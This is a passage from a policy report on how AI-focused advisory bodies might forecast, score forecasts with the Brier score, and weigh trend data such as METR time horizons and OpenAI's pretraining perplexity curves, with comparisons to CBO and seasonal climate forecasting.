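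Governments could quote signed dissents selectively, and a member from an authoritarian country might not feel free to sign one or to refuse. Anonymous counts of members' views would avoid the second problem. If an official in Nairobi learned that 37 members thought loss of control was a serious risk and three did not, she would know much more than she can learn from either report now. A split of 22 to 18 would also be important for her to know.

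## Forecasting bodies and their scored records

Most readers of a scientific panel's report can't check its judgments, so they have to trust the panel. But when a forecast gives a probability and a deadline, anyone can later compare it with the outcome, including people who dislike the forecaster and don't understand the methods used.

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Their credentials could not show who was right, but a record of past forecasts can at least show who has usually been right. Researchers now call the people with the best records on geopolitical questions "superforecasters".

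### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the result, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

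Suppose two bodies forecast the same ten events, and six of them happen. The first body said 90% every time. It was off by 0.1 on six events and by 0.9 on four, so its score, the average squared error, is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The second said 60% every time and scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, which is better. The first body was right more often than not, but it would have had a better score, 0.25, if it had said 50% every time.

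The second body was perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten events it rated at 60% happened. But it did only slightly better than a coin flip, because it gave the same probability to the events that happened and those that didn't. A third body that said 80% for the six events that happened and 30% for the other four would score 0.06. An official deciding which of ten threats to prepare for would much rather have the third body's advice, even though the second was better calibrated.

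Squaring the errors also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score. An adviser who inflates a danger to get a minister's attention will therefore end up with a worse record, provided that somebody scores the forecasts.

### What scoring misses

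Scores are least useful for the events that worry governments most. Suppose one body puts the chance that an AI system shuts down a national power grid at 5% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and the first is right. There is about a 60% chance that ten years pass without a shutdown, in which case the second body will have the better score. If there is one shutdown in those ten years, the scores will be 0.093 and 0.100, a difference few people would notice. It would take many decades, or many similar countries, to tell these bodies apart.

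The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The 38 were short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The organizers wanted to know whether forecasters' accuracy on these questions was linked to their estimates of existential risk. A link would show which estimates the better short-term forecasters favored, but not whether those estimates were correct.

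When a forecasting question is vague, people can argue about whether the forecast was right even after the events have happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks well-known public predictions as hits or misses, and it counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Someone who counted programmers' coding agents as part of the workforce could have marked it as a hit. A forecasting body can avoid most such arguments by specifying beforehand what counts and who decides, but precise questions tend to be narrower than what officials want to know. For example, a model's score on a published hacking test is easy to verify, but officials may want to know whether the model is dangerous to banks, which is harder to verify.

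Policy advice also consists largely of conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The same problem arises when a senator asks how much a licensing law would reduce cyberattacks. If the law passes, events can test the forecast of attacks with the law but not the forecast without it, and answering the senator's question requires comparing the two.

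Some good warnings also look like bad forecasts. Suppose a body says there is a 40% chance that criminals will use a new model to attack a water utility within six months. The developer adds a filter in response, and no attack occurs. The body scores 0.16 on the question, while a complacent rival that said 5% scores 0.0025. The body could protect itself by forecasting what will happen "if nobody acts", but nobody can score that conditional forecast. It might do better to also forecast separately whether the developer will act, since that can be observed.

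### How forecasts about AI have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

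| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
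| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. He thinks he went wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the slower one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. An improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

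The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey answered by more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 on that question.

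Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The record therefore supports the claim that most groups underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but not a general rule that more dramatic forecasts about AI are better.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he mostly compared people's middle estimates with the outcomes instead of computing scores. The questions are also closely related. If AI improves faster than people expected, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so five misses in the same direction may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

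AI Forecast Ledger's results look quite different. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders (Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk), and in all four cases the person had expected too much. The two records conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The Ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and five predictions is a very small sample.

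*AI 2027* is a scenario with many concrete predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the grade is easier to believe because it showed that they had expected faster progress than occurred.

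### What the expert panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has more systematic data. In this tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

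The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second round had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

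The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts expected much faster progress than the public did. The experts differed little from the superforecasters, but usually expected more progress where they did differ. The paper found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists.

In its eighth round, LEAP again asked its panel how AI will affect society by 2040, a question from its first round in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel also forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Nobody can score the 2040 question for many years. But if a panelist's answer changes greatly in a year, or doesn't change at all after a series of surprises, an official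 can learn something about how that panelist treats evidence.

The institute also revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error involving the "metaprediction" framing of one LEAP question. A metaprediction asks people to predict what others will conclude instead of asking directly about the world. Even a body that keeps careful scores needs outsiders who can read the exact wording of its questions.

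### Who belongs on a forecasting panel

Company leaders made more accurate forecasts than most groups in Todd's comparison, but they profit when people expect rapid progress. An advisory body that wanted the best forecasts might therefore be tempted to recruit people with the largest conflicts of interest.

Executives may have forecast well because they know more. An executive who has already seen next spring's model has an advantage in predicting what models will do next spring. But executives also have a reason to predict rapid progress whether or not they expect it, since such predictions attract investors and staff. Progress was fast throughout the last 18 months, so their forecasts would have looked accurate under either explanation. If executives predicted a slowdown and it happened, that would be better evidence that they know more.

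Executives also partly control the outcomes they predict. A chief executive who predicts that a model will come out by June can tell the staff to hurry. This makes the forecast more accurate, but the ability to do it wouldn't help a government predict how criminals will use the model.

The body should probably collect forecasts from company insiders without letting them run the panel. It could publish and score those forecasts separately, and somebody with no stake in the answers could write the questions. If insiders keep forecasting more accurately than everyone else, officials can give their forecasts more weight. The scores will also show if insiders do better only when the optimistic answer is right, as long as the body also asks questions where that answer may be wrong, such as those about employment.

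Recruiting from more academic fields would probably not have corrected the error, since LEAP's experts gave much the same answers whatever their field, but it might still make the panel look fairer. To improve accuracy, a body would do better to choose people by their scores on recent AI questions, though a forecaster who scored well when progress was fast may simply always expect fast progress.

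Another option is to ask AI systems. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In the latest contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

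With AI forecasting systems, a small advisory body could forecast hundreds of questions instead of a few. But nobody yet knows how well these systems handle conditional questions. A body that asked ChatGPT how quickly OpenAI would progress would also be relying on a product of the company it was trying to assess. Scoring the forecasts would help, because bias should lower an AI system's score as it does a person's.

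### Extending a trend

Some forecasters extend the past trend of a measurement instead of asking people for their judgment. METR and Epoch AI do the best-known work of this kind. The basic method is to plot models' results against their release dates, fit a line and continue it.

METR's time horizon originally doubled about every seven months. For models released from 2024 on, it doubled about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update. If models can do ten-hour tasks today, they would reach 80-hour tasks in 21 months on the older trend and in less than 11 on the newer one.

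The trend may be more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, raises the whole line without making it steeper. But if METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

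Forecasters also have to decide whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, one of four measures showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That measure gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models to work under those limits. A forecaster who relied on that measure alone would have missed the change.

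### OpenAI's pretraining data

In November 2026, OpenAI gave trend forecasters a new kind of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped developers would use the measure to agree on shared safety limits.

The measure, log-perplexity, is itself a way of scoring forecasts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and log-perplexity is the average score across every word or word fragment in the test text. A model that gave the right word a 50% chance scores 0.69 for it, and one that gave it 25% scores 1.39, so lower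 is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI test results for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. They left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines, meeting at a breakpoint, to the models' log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 17% a year after it.

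The size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. METR puts it at about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may have distorted the earlier part of the curve.

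A bigger question is whether the steep part of the curve will continue. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sudden drop is mostly catching up, and a forecaster who extended the steep line through 2027 would greatly overestimate progress. If the drop instead reflects AI speeding up the research, the steep line might even underestimate progress. Both explanations fit the same points, so forecasters can't choose between them from the curve alone.

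Log-perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning, which can improve benchmark results without much change in log-perplexity. An official would still need to know what a given log-perplexity means in practice. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values.

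METR could do this analysis only because OpenAI chose to release the numbers. OpenAI also chose the test text, which outsiders do not have, and when to publish. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Encouragingly, Kaplan (2026) responded twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve "in kind" while noting that companies rarely share such data. By METR's reading, Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though less clearly. The companies used different test texts, so the levels of the two curves are not directly comparable.

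Neither company has to publish next year's figures. A forecasting body that relied on them could lose its best data series just when a company had something to hide, and it would struggle to tell whether the company was withholding an embarrassing result or protecting an ordinary trade secret. If the figures became the basis for a limit on training, as Pachocki proposed, the companies would also have a reason to choose test texts that made their models look further from the limit.

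### Budgets and rainfall

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has made forecasts for politicians for half a century, and it outlived OTA partly because Congress needs its numbers to pass laws. It regularly publishes reviews of its own errors, some of which compare its economic forecasts with the White House's and with the average of private forecasts. That comparison is fairer than a list of CBO's errors alone, because almost all forecasters fail to predict recessions.

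CBO's most famous miss came in January 2001, when it projected that the federal government would run surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6.1 trillion. CBO's projections assume that current laws stay in force, but Congress went on to cut taxes and raise spending. In 2012, CBO published an accounting of the gap that attributed most of it to later laws and the rest to the economy and other factors.

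AI forecasters could copy this. A body that forecasts cyberattacks on the assumption that no new rules pass could estimate two years later how much of its error came from new rules and how much from its own misjudgment. These estimates would require some judgment, and the body would be tempted to blame the rules, but they would still be much more informative than a single score. Critics could challenge them if the body published how it made them.

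CBO gives its forecasts to everyone at the same time, and members of Congress have staff who can read them. Seasonal climate forecasts, like those from the climate institute that Agrawala, Broad and Guston (2001) studied as a boundary organization, reach people much less evenly. In Cash and colleagues' research, for example, farmers in southern Africa often got the forecasts late.

A forecast like this can leave some people worse off even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If it gives drought a 60% chance in September, a bank can refuse loans to farmers for seed. A large farm with savings can plant a hardier crop, while a small farmer who needed the loan may plant nothing. If the rains then come, the bank has lost a little business, but the small farmer has lost a year's harvest.

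Forecasts about AI could divide people in the same way. A credible forecast that models will soon do most of an accountant's work would help investors and software companies immediately, but it might lead employers to stop hiring trainees before any model could replace them. Even if the forecasters had a good Brier score, accountants could reasonably ask who chose the question, who saw the answer first, and whether anyone had considered what accountants were supposed to do with it.
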